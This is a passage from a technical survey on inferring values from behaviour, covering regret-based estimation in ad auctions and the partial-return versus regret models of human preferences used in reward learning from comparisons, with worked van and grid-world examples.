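| 10 | 6.80 | 9.32 | 8.99 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 8.84 | 9.32 | 9.20 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 9.52 | 9.32 | 9.27 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 10.20 | 9.32 | 9.34 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Among whole numbers, 13 gives the lowest regret. With fractions allowed, the minimum would be at 13.7, the same as the equilibrium estimate.

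But regret rises much faster above 13 than below it. If $x$ were 16, the first player would have lost a lot by choosing Down so often, whereas if it were 10, the occasional choice of Up would have cost little. The quantal-regret method takes account of this by averaging all the possible values, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_x x\, e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(x)}}{\sum_x e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(x)}}.$$

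With $\lambda = 3$ and whole numbers from 0 to 100, the numerator is about 41.1 and the denominator is about 4.05, so the estimate is about 10.2, compared with a true value of 10.

Some of this accuracy is luck. If $x$ were below 9, Up would give a lower payoff than Down whatever the second player did, and the participants, who knew the payoffs, would have had no reason to choose it. An analyst who excluded values below 9 would get an estimate of about 11.9, which is still closer to 10 than the other two estimates.

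The weights come from assuming that people are exponentially less likely to play in ways that leave more regret, which applies the logistic rule to a whole history of choices. Nisan and Noti also need a simplifying assumption about how these probabilities add up, and they admit that it isn't a realistic model of behaviour. They therefore justify the method mainly by its accuracy. Over 108 sessions of 12 games, the root mean square error was 3.41 for equilibrium, 3.25 for minimum regret and 2.29 for quantal regret. In games where the two players' payoffs always had the same sum, minimum regret did better when the analyst used this fact to combine the evidence from both players, with an error of 1.66 against 1.94 for quantal regret.

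### An auction experiment with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the minimum-regret method on auctions like Bing's. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 120 people played advertisers in groups of five. Each session consisted of 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. The experimenters randomly gave each player a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click and paid players according to their final balance. The five ad positions had click rates from 2% to 38%. Half the sessions used VCG and half used GSP. In half the sessions of each type, players had to work out their own value from their earnings.

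The players changed their bids more and more often as the session went on instead of settling into an equilibrium. They did this even in VCG auctions where they knew their value and could have bid it throughout. In the GSP sessions, bids fitted the equilibrium the researchers tested in only 13.3% of auctions.

Nisan and Noti estimated the players' values from the last 750 auctions in each session and compared the estimates with the true values. For VCG auctions, they used the standard method, which takes a player's average bid as her value. For GSP auctions, they used two standard methods. One assumes that each player's average bid was the best response to the range of bids she faced, and the other assumes a particular equilibrium with the same prices as VCG.

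| Method | Error in VCG | Error in GSP |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 23.37% | 25.51% |
| Average bid | 23.38% | – |
| Best response | – | 28.94% |
| Equilibrium with VCG prices | – | 30.60% |

The errors are root mean squares, as a percentage of the true value. Only one difference in the table, between 25.51% and 30.60%, was statistically significant at the 5% level. The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the same procedure worked for both auctions. But an error of about a quarter is large for a search engine that wants to set prices.

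Much of the error came from players with low values. Players who valued a click at 45 coins earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them. Those who valued a click at 21 coins fell short by over 50% because they bid too much. The gap was smaller in coins, since low-value players mostly won positions that attracted few clicks.

The minimum-regret method selects a value that would justify the bids, so it overestimated the values of people who overbid. In GSP auctions, the estimates for the lowest-value players averaged 137% of their true values, or about 29 coins instead of 21. Low-value players' regret stayed high to the end of the experiment, although Nekipelov and colleagues had suggested that high regret might show that a bidder was still learning.

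The experimenters assigned the values at random, so the overbidding cannot be due to differences in education or character. Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value players kept trying to win out of frustration, because sensible bidding left them near the bottom almost every time. Whether this was a mistake depends on what they wanted. The researchers knew how much players earned per click, but some players may also have enjoyed beating the others. For those players, 29 coins might be a fair measure of what winning was worth, even though it is the wrong value for a click.

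The quantal-regret method reduced these errors considerably. The next table gives root mean square errors in coins, based on all 1,500 auctions.

| Method | VCG | GSP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 |
| Minimum regret | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 5.09 |

The improvement was greatest for the players with the two lowest values. Their regret rises slowly as the assumed value falls, because they would have won little anyway, so averaging over the whole curve lowers the estimate. The method still overestimated low values and underestimated the highest one. The results held for a wide range of $\lambda$, which matters because an analyst with real auction data would not know the true values and so could not use them to tune $\lambda$.

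### Predicting bids and estimating costs

Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, also used Bing data, covering thousands of advertisers over two weeks. They estimated each advertiser's value by quantal regret, which gave steadier results from day to day than minimum regret. They then fitted a learning rule that moves the bid a small step in the direction that would have raised the last hour's profit, and used it to predict later bids.

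When the later bids resembled the earlier ones, this learning model's average error was 12.0%, slightly worse than the best machine-learning method's 10.4%. The researchers also trained the methods on bids made at night and tested them on days when bids were clearly higher. In this test, the learning model's error was 16.5%, compared with 19.1% for the best machine-learning method that used only past bids. A model that assumes advertisers always best respond to the last hour did worse than the learning model in both tests, with errors of 27.4% and 19.7%.

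Noti and Syrgkanis also modelled advertisers as valuing the visibility of their ads, apart from any clicks. This lowered the median error from 9.3% to 7.8%. Advertisers probably do value being seen, so estimates that count only clicks, including those from the first Bing study, may attribute some of that value to the clicks.

The same approach can estimate a seller's costs from prices. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, applied it to a digital marketplace for used smartphones. They assumed that the sellers minimise regret as learning algorithms do, and found lower markups than on centralised platforms.

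Such estimates can be badly wrong if sellers are not competing. Suppose two shops both charge €8 for an item that costs them €2, and each sells 50. Prices are in whole euros, and if one shop had charged €7, it would have sold all 100. Its profit would have risen from €300 to €500, so its true regret is €200. But if the analyst doesn't know the cost and assumes it is €6, both prices give a profit of €100 and the regret is zero. The minimum-regret method would therefore overestimate the cost and underestimate the markup.

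Regulators would face this problem if they audited pricing algorithms for collusion. Hartline describes a proposal to require low swap regret, which means that a seller could not have gained much by replacing every use of one price with another. This standard is stricter than low hindsight regret, which some algorithms can meet while still being open to manipulation by a rival. But in a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, an audit could still pass algorithms that had settled on high prices, because the prices looked competitive for sellers with higher costs. An auditor with independent evidence of costs could avoid this error.

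When software places the bids, its user may have reasons to give it a false value. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies the strategic choices of such users. If the software learns well, its bids will have low regret for the value the user reported, so an analyst will recover that value rather than the user's true one.

### What a learner's behaviour reveals

Inference is easier in auctions because the analyst knows how many clicks each bid would have brought and what they would have cost, and has to infer only the value of a click. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which the observer sees the actions but not their rewards. Their example is a service that recommends films to someone who is still discovering which genres she likes.

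They prove that low regret then reveals little more than the best action. Suppose the viewer watches thrillers every night. She has no regret if she values only thrillers, but she also has none if she values all genres equally, just as equal rewards fitted the taxi driver who always waited at the station. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any method of estimating the rewards from it must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

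Predicting a good choice is much easier. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a system that recommends whatever the viewer watched last will have a total regret at most 1 greater than hers. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) similarly evaluates its predictions by their regret under the agent's own valuation. Such predictions are enough for choosing a film from the same catalogue, but not if the service loses its thrillers and has to know what she likes next best.

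The observer can learn more if the viewer chooses by the logistic rule and her estimates of the rewards approach their true values. Suppose she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. With $\beta = 1$, thrillers are worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, more than westerns. Her early experiments distort these shares, but less and less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the total error that grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks.

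However, this viewer never achieves low regret, because she keeps watching westerns a tenth of the time. Her continuing mistakes reveal the strength of her preferences, as they did for the person who sometimes stayed one step from the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that the viewer could follow the logistic model perfectly only if she knew the exact value of every option.

Other methods infer preferences from how behaviour changes during learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer looks for a reward that explains each update to the learner's policy, since an update shows what the learner treats as an improvement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) covers learners who don't share their policies. Its method estimates the successive policies from the observed actions, then trains a neural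 network to estimate the reward. This worked on simple motion-planning problems, but people may not improve by the small, regular steps that such methods assume.

Watching someone learn can even be more informative than watching an expert. Suppose two viewers both end up watching only thrillers, but one gave up on comedies after a single film and the other after ten. If they learn in the same way and were equally unlucky in their choice of films, the first probably likes comedies less. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) shows that a learner's behaviour can reveal differences between rewards that fixed behaviour cannot. It also finds that estimates get worse when the observer assumes a learner's behaviour is fixed. In most cases, modelling the person as learning was enough to do well, even with the wrong settings for how they learned.

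## Judging a delivery van: reward collected or quality of decisions

The advertisers and film viewers in the last section chose for themselves. From here on, the analyst wants to know the values of a judge, who compares two short recordings of someone or something else. Judging is often easier than acting, since many people who could not park a lorry can tell good parking from bad. But the analyst now has to assume what the judge looks for in a recording.

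Since Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), researchers have usually assumed that judges follow the logistic choice rule and score each segment by its partial return, which is the sum of its rewards.

Knox and colleagues object to the partial-return model with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall when the clip ends. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet and the second has lost some for the scrape, so the model predicts that judges will favour the car that is about to crash.

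### Segment regret

In 2022 Knox and colleagues proposed that judges look instead at how good the decisions in a segment are. If every action has a certain result and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V(s_T)\Big],$$

where $s_0$ and $s_T$ are its first and last states. The bracket is the best total still possible after these moves, so the regret is what the moves have cost compared with acting perfectly. The logistic rule applies as before, with negative regret as the score.

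Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step gives a reward of −1. In one segment the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away from it.

| Segment | Value at start | Partial return | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Judges who go by partial return will be evenly split, while those who go by regret will prefer the first segment 98% of the time. The same thing happens in chess, where the only reward comes at the end, so most short segments have equal partial returns however well the players move.

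In a task without chance, the two models differ only in the values of the first and last states. They agree whenever both segments start in the same place and run to the end of the task, because the starting values cancel and no reward follows the end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which simulates human judgements instead of collecting them, therefore compares whole trajectories by summed reward, because the same rule would misrepresent how people judge short segments. But a judgement about a long trajectory doesn't show which part was good.

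### Good decisions and good outcomes

The formula above gives misleading results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs €2 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying €1,000. Buying it loses €1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy, and $V = 0$. If someone buys the ticket and wins, the formula gives a regret of $0 - 998 = -998$, which makes a poor decision look better than the best decision.

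Knox and colleagues therefore remove the effect of luck. The luck in a step is the difference between what followed the action and what the action was worth on average, $[r_t + V(s_{t+1})] - Q(s_t,a_t)$. Adding this to the regret of each step cancels everything that depends on the actual result:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A(s_t,a_t).$$

This is segment regret as defined at the start.

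| What the person does | Partial return | Regret before correction | Luck | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and loses | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Buys and wins | 998 | −998 | 999 | 1 |

A judge who uses partial return ranks buying a winning ticket first, not buying second, and buying a losing ticket last. A judge who uses segment regret ranks not buying first and treats the two purchases as equally bad. Knox and colleagues describe this as the difference between preferences over outcomes and preferences over decisions.

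It isn't obvious whether people's preferences express the reward collected or the quality of the decisions. Many people would surely name the winner if asked which of two lottery players did better. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked. They also note that the uncorrected formula would suit people who judge by outcomes but still consider where a segment starts and ends.

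The two kinds of judgement also carry different information, so an analyst who had both would know more than one who had only one kind. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

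### Why judgements by regret identify optimal behaviour

Knox and colleagues prove that segment regret is identifiable, so unlimited judgements by it would determine which behaviour is optimal. Suppose that judges compare every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, over and over again. The argument has four steps:

1. Regret is never below zero, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal.
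2. Judges who go by regret choose the segment with less regret more than half the time. The segments that no other segment beats are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. Every optimal action appears in one of these unbeaten segments, namely one that starts with that action and continues optimally. No other action appears in any of them, so together they show which actions are optimal in each state.
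4. Any reward that reproduces all the judges' choices must produce the same unbeaten segments, and therefore the same optimal behaviour.

The proof doesn't use the logistic curve, so it works for judges who never make a mistake and for any pattern of mistakes in which judges still favour the lower regret more often than not. Perfect choices reveal more here than they did for the taxi driver who always waited at the station, because a judge comparing the station with the airport could say she was indifferent.

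The result covers only the environment the judges watched. Perfect judgements by regret show which mistake is worse, but not by how much. Even noisy judgements cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping.

### Three failures of partial return

A van can collect a lot of reward in three steps and end up stranded, so a high partial return isn't a sign of optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues show three situations in which even an unlimited number of judgements based on partial return can leave the best behaviour undetermined.

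If a judge compares trips by partial return, the reward collected on each trip, and makes no mistakes, her preferences may not reveal which decision is better. Suppose a van can take a safe road with a reward of 0 or a risky road with a reward of either 11 or −10, with equal chances. The risky road averages 0.5, so the van should take it. If the higher reward were 9 instead of 11, the risky road would average −0.5 and the van should take the safe one. In both cases, the judge ranks the lucky risky trip first, the safe trip second and the unlucky risky trip last, so we can't tell from her rankings which road the van should take. A judge who goes by regret prefers both risky trips to the safe one when the higher reward is 11, and the safe trip to both risky ones when it is 9.

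In theory, noise in the judgements would solve the problem. Under the logistic rule, a judge prefers the safe trip to the lucky one about 17 times in a million if the prize is 11, and about 123 times in a million if it is 9. But few projects could collect enough comparisons to detect the difference, and Knox and colleagues object to relying on people's mistakes to follow the assumed pattern exactly. They also simulated ten grids with squares that gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability. Rewards learned from 3,000 judgements by partial return never led to near-optimal behaviour, with or without noise, while rewards learned from judgements by regret always did.

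The failure can also occur when nothing is random. Suppose a van can get home in one step that costs 3 or in two equally costly ordinary steps. If each ordinary step costs 1, the longer way is better (2 against 3), but if each costs 2, it is worse (4 against 3). A judge who compares single steps by partial return prefers an ordinary step to the expensive one in both cases, so her choices are again the same.

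Partial return also fails when trajectories can differ in length, as in any task that ends at a goal. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward can make it best never to finish, as in the example of the person one step from a goal. But adding $c$ does not change any judgement between segments of equal length, whether or not the judgements are noisy.

Researchers can partly repair this by including segments that end early and treating everything after the end as worth zero. If one segment ends after one step and the other continues for three, adding $c$ changes the difference by $2c$, so the judgements depend on $c$. However, this assumes that judges also think nothing of value happens after the end. A judge might reasonably think that a van that finishes early can start another delivery.

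The last failure concerns discounting when segments have only one step. Suppose the van can collect a reward of 1 now and stop, or wait a step and then collect 2. Waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the 2 worth 1.8 now, but worse with a factor of 0.4, which makes it worth 0.8. The partial return of a single step is just its immediate reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect judgements based on partial return. But it changes the regret of collecting the 1, which is 0.8 with a factor of 0.9 and zero with a factor of 0.4.

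These results show what each model would reveal if people followed it. They don't show that people follow either one.

### Fifty people judge a van

To test this, Knox and colleagues had people judge a van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the delivery. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A roadblock costs another $1, and a coin earns $1. Coins stay in place, but the van cannot profit by circling one because each move costs at least as much as the coin earns.

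Participants learned these rules by driving the van, on practice maps and then on the map used in the test. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long, and could choose either segment, call them equal or say they couldn't tell. The researchers recruited 143 people online. They excluded 58 who did poorly on questions about the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred a van that hit a sheep to one that didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable judgements.

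The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate how well each model predicted the judgements. They fitted only the scale of the rewards and tested each model on judgements left out of the fitting. The loss in the table is the cross-entropy loss described at the start, and lower is better. The last column converts it into the probability that the model typically gave to the judge's actual choice.

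| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither model came close to explaining all of them. Adding a fixed probability that a judge answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve the predictions.

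The model in the last row gives separate weights to the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The weights that best fitted the judgements were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore counted the value of where the van ended up almost as much as regret predicts, but adjusted for the value of where it started only about half as much. As a result, they would give a van that started next to its destination too much credit for arriving.

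Another test compared pairs of segments that had the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more (the correlation was at least 0.3). This improvement should not have mattered if they judged only by partial return. The result is the clearest evidence against the pure partial-return model because it doesn't depend on the exact form of regret.

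### Learning the rewards

Predicting people's judgements is only a step towards learning what they want. We also need to know whether a system that learns rewards from those judgements will drive well.

Regret is harder to use for this purpose. The best behaviour depends on the rewards the analyst is trying to find, so in principle a computer has to solve the van's whole planning problem again for every guess. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a collection of policies in advance and recording how often each would drive over brick, collect coins and so on from each starting square. The value of a policy under any guessed rewards is then a weighted sum of these counts, and the highest value in the collection approximates $V$. To keep the test fair, they removed any policy that was optimal under the true rewards.

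The first test of both models used 100 randomly generated maps and simulated judges. Each model learned from judges who followed that model exactly. The table shows the number of maps on which each model produced near-optimal driving, meaning a score above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1.

| Judgements | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
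| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret model did better than the partial return model at every size. Part of the reason may be that the segments were only three moves long. In a further test with segments of up to 20 moves, partial return improved as segments got longer, and the two models did about equally well at 20. That makes sense, because long segments are closer to complete deliveries, on which the models agree.

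Both models did worse when the researchers gave them judgements that followed the other model. The regret model did worse with partial-return judgements than the partial-return model did with regret judgements, so assuming regret is riskier if the analyst has no idea how people judge.

They then divided the human judgements into sets of different sizes and tested both models on them. With sets of about 180 judgements or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often, so its practical advantage on this map was that it needed fewer judgements.

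But this comparison favours partial return more than it appears to, because Knox and colleagues collected extra data to help it. Their first 1,437 judgements contained no pairs in which one segment ended before the other. With only these judgements, the rewards learned using partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while those learned using regret scored 0.999. The researchers then collected judgements on segments that ended early, which removed the problem of the unknown constant. An analyst who didn't know about this problem could easily have collected over a thousand judgements and trained a van that performed worse than random driving.

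### Repeating the experiment

The later study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly tested whether training and wording can change how people judge, but its control groups were not influenced in this way, so they repeat the experiment. In the next table, a model is correct if it gives the better score to the segment the judge preferred.

| Control group | Judges | Regret correct | Partial return correct |
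|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van, first group | 10 | 68.8% | 53.7% |
| Delivery van, second group | 9 | 69.9% | 54.8% |
| Spaceship | 10 | 72.9% | 60.0% |

The spaceship task used a different map and different rewards. In another control group, regret was right 55.9% of the time and partial return 48.6%. This group seems to consist mostly of the 2022 data, since both have the same number of judges and of extra judgements.

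The gap is consistent, but ties may explain some of it. Most moves in these tasks earn the same reward, so partial return often predicts no preference, which presumably counts as wrong when the judge states one. In these three groups, both segments in a pair also started in the same place, so the value of the first state cancels. The results therefore support the idea that judges look ahead, but can't show whether they allow for a good or bad start.

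When the researchers chose segments at random, partial return again often failed to produce good driving. It succeeded more often when they added 50 artificial judgements on pairs in which one van reached the destination early and the other kept driving.

All these experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers, and all taught participants the rewards beforehand. This was necessary for checking the answers, but it makes the judges unusual. They had a single agreed goal, expressed in money or points, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't understand it, which was 93 of 143 people in 2022 and about half in the later van groups. A person judging a household robot has to work out what she wants as she watches, and may give more weight to what she can see in the clip. It is still unknown whether she would also judge by regret.

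There is also little evidence on whether people judge decisions or outcomes. The 2022 map involved no chance, so the formulas with and without the correction for luck gave the same answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the van to a random other tunnel. Entering one is a good gamble only when the van is far from its destination. In a control group of ten people, the version without the correction was right 67.8% of the time and segment regret 65.9%. With at most 500 judgements, the two differ by fewer than ten, which is too few to show which better describes how people judge.

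### Judges with mistaken beliefs

To judge by regret, a person must know what the best behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues chose a map on which bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find, so their judges must sometimes have been wrong about the best route. Regret still predicted their preferences better than partial return did, which suggests that it remains useful when judges make small mistakes.

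Systematic mistakes are more serious. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In one segment it takes a step towards the left edge of a grid, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. A judge may prefer the first segment if she believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right. If the grid doesn't wrap around and the analyst assumes that the judge knows this, he will infer from the regret model that there is something valuable at the left edge. A robot trained on that reward would go there instead of to the treasure.

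Here, as with Alice's unopened map, a false belief looks like a strange preference. This problem matters most when people want help from AI because they don't know the best course of action themselves.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a different score, the bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_t r_t + \hat V(s_T).$$

Here $\hat V$ is the judge's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow, and the analyst learns both $\hat V$ and the rewards from her choices. In the example, the analyst would find a high $\hat V$ at the left edge but no reward there, and could then discard $\hat V$ and plan with the correct map. Someone who prefers chess segments in which the opponent loses a queen may likewise care only about winning. In that case, her preference for the capture belongs in $\hat V$, because it comes from her belief that the capture will help win the game.

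They prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents how the judge ranks complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. Then, in any pair of $r$ and $\hat V$ that fits all her choices between segments, $r$ ranks complete futures as she does. The theorem applies to tasks that go on forever, where adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of futures. It also requires that the starting point eventually stops mattering in the futures she imagines.

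The method also works for judges who go by partial return, whose $\hat V$ is zero everywhere. It works for judges who go by regret too, provided that they and the system have correct and consistent beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on simulated choices and recovered the reward even when the simulated judge was wrong about the environment.

The van's judges gave the value of the first state a weight of −0.53, between regret's −1 and the bootstrapped return's 0. Knox and colleagues tried a version of the bootstrapped return that used correct values, but it never learned better rewards from the human judgements than regret did. Their judges had practised on the map and mostly knew how it worked, however, so the test provides little evidence about judges with false beliefs, for whom Marklund and Van Roy designed their model.

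Other researchers also think that judges look ahead, but these researchers don't fully adopt the regret model. Marklund and Van Roy point out that even in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the rewards learned by assuming partial return seemed to reflect later rewards. *SP3O* (2026) uses a score between partial return and regret, on the grounds that people who watch a segment can imagine how it would continue even if they don't know the best possible behaviour. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the comparison with the best alternative and applies it to judgements of unfinished reasoning.

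Many successful systems nevertheless assume that people judge by partial return. In the slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox lists the reason for this success as an open question. One possible answer is that when people judge by regret, a system built to learn their rewards learns the optimal advantage instead, and can still behave well when it uses that as a reward.

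## Small grid worlds: regret-based judgements read as reward

Knox and colleagues examined this possibility in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, using a short proof and experiments on grid worlds, which are maps small enough for a computer to calculate the best behaviour exactly. Simulated judges made all the comparisons based on regret.

### One calculation, two interpretations

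The analyst does the same calculation under both preference models. A table or a neural network $g$ scores every move. The analyst adds up the scores in each segment, applies the logistic choice rule to the two totals and fits $g$ by maximum likelihood. The fitted $g$ approaches the reward if the judges judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret, because a segment's advantages add up to its negated regret. An analyst who assumes partial return will call $g$ a reward in both cases, and will then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises its total.

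A map with three squares shows the difference. A van on the far square can only drive to the near square. From there it can go back or drive to its destination, which ends the delivery. Every move has a reward of −1.

| Move | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Far to near | −1 | 0 |
| Near to destination | −1 | 0 |
| Near to far | −1 | −2 |

Going back has an advantage of −2 because it adds two moves to the delivery.

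### Why the exact advantage works as a reward

Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. No advantage is above zero, and in every state at least one action has an advantage of exactly zero. With advantages as rewards, a policy can therefore never collect more than zero in total, and it collects exactly zero by always choosing a zero-scoring action. The optimal value of every state under the new reward is then zero, so the new action value is

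$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = A(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{new}}(s')] = A(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A(s,a).$$

The best actions under the new reward are those with the highest advantage, which are the optimal actions of the original task. The argument works for any reward whose maximum in every state is zero.

In this equation the discount factor multiplies zero, so the policy is the same whatever value the analyst chooses. This removes the problem with discounting that partial return has when segments have only one step. If people judge by regret, the advantages already reflect their discount factor.

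The advantage is also easier to learn from than the true reward. On the three-square map, a program learning by trial and error from the true reward loses 1 whichever way the van moves, and only later moves show that going back was a mistake. With the advantage as reward, it loses 2 as soon as the van goes back. Potential-based shaping turns the true reward into the advantage when the state value is used as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended this potential in 1999 because it leaves little to learn.

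Knox and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random grids using Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimate of an action's value after each move. It learned fastest from the exact advantages, more slowly from advantages estimated from 100,000 noiseless judgements, and slowest from the true rewards. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage, without reinforcement learning, did better than all three. An analyst who knows that the scores are advantages can therefore avoid the extra computation of reinforcement learning.

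### Loops that never end and deliveries that end too soon

The proof covers exact advantages, and estimates have errors. One error can survive any number of judgements. As with partial return, comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every score. Suppose the estimates for the van are all 1.5 too high:

| Move | Exact advantage | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Far to near | 0 | 1.5 |
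| Near to destination | 0 | 1.5 |
| Near to far | −2 | −0.5 |
| Round trip between near and far | −2 | 1 |

If the van takes the highest-scoring action, it still drives to the destination, because 1.5 is more than −0.5. But if the analyst treats the estimates as rewards, every round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the best policy is then to drive back and forth forever.

The opposite error matters when a task should continue. Suppose a patrol van earns 1 for every move on a similar map, where the third square is an exit that ends its shift. The estimates are −0.5 for each patrol move and −3 for leaving. The van correctly stays on patrol if it always takes the highest-scoring action. But if it treats the same estimates as rewards, it leaves as soon as it can, because losing 3 once is better than losing 1 on every round trip.

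Knox and colleagues call any segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. They predicted that, when the scores are treated as rewards, the loop with the highest total score would determine whether the agent finishes. If that total is positive, the agent avoids finishing, and if it is negative, the agent finishes even when it should carry on. The bias does no harm when it favours the behaviour the task requires.

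They tested this on 90 tiny grids, three or five squares long and one or two wide. The best policy was to finish on 60 of the grids and to keep moving forever on the other 30. For each grid, they estimated advantages from 10, 100 or 1,000 judgements, with segments of one or two moves, and with or without noise in the judgements. That made 1,080 runs. Treating the scores as rewards and using them directly gave different results in only 75 runs, and 73 of those differences went in the predicted direction. In the other two runs, both methods were near-optimal. (The paper's table of predictions appears to have the two methods the wrong way round, since its text explains the effect as described here.)

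The prediction came from a study of 90 small grids and was apparently tested on the same ones, so 73 out of 75 may overstate its accuracy on new tasks. But it also follows from simple arithmetic and is probably right. Its practical use is limited because Knox and colleagues don't know what makes the best loop's total positive or negative, so an analyst can't tell in advance which bias to expect.

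Researchers had already met this problem in work on learning from demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a similar three-state example to show that a popular imitation method could reward an agent more for going round in circles than for copying an expert who went straight to the goal. The method's rewards were never negative, so longer episodes earned more. Another common version had only negative rewards, which encouraged the agent to end the episode early.

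*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned this example into two tests, one with a reward of 1 for every move and the other with a reward of −1. A method that learned from comparisons performed like an expert in some runs and no better than chance in others. It compared segments of equal length and ignored early endings, so every segment looked equally good and its initial random scores never changed. The simulated judges in these tests compared segments by their true reward, so the problem can arise whether people judge by reward or by regret.

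Many researchers avoid this problem by giving every episode the same number of moves, so that adding a constant to the reward at each move changes every policy's return by the same amount. By default, the reward-learning library imitation blocks several methods from training on tasks of varying length. Its documentation warns that some popular tests, such as balancing a pole on a cart, require a method to learn only whether rewards are positive or negative, so a method that happens to be biased towards the right sign can pass. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may have adopted fixed lengths partly because partial return did so badly without them. If so, the published successes of partial return come partly from tasks that hide its main weakness.

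### Judging what happens after the end

Another remedy is to include segments that continue past the end, with every further step scoring zero. A three-step segment can then consist of two moves to the destination and one step of waiting. The same change partly repaired partial return for the delivery van.

Suppose a judge compares this segment with one in which the van drives from far to near, back to far and to near again. The regrets are 0 and 2, so the judge prefers the first segment 88% of the time. With the estimates that are 1.5 too high, the two totals are 3 and 2.5, so the predicted rate is only 62%. The prediction now differs from the judgements, so training will reduce the constant error.

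Knox and colleagues tried this on 30 random grids with segments of three steps. When they treated the estimates as rewards, including steps after the end significantly improved performance for every number of judgements except the smallest, 300. The added steps made little difference when they used the estimates directly, since a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. Adding the steps moved the best score in each state closer to zero, especially with more judgements, but not all the way.

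An analyst could make the highest score in each state zero by subtracting it from all the scores in that state. On the 90 tiny grids, this removed every difference between the two methods, but Knox and colleagues advise against it. The subtraction could change which policies are optimal if the judges actually went by partial return, and an analyst who is sure they went by regret can just take the highest-scoring action without it.

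### Should analysts rely on the mistake?

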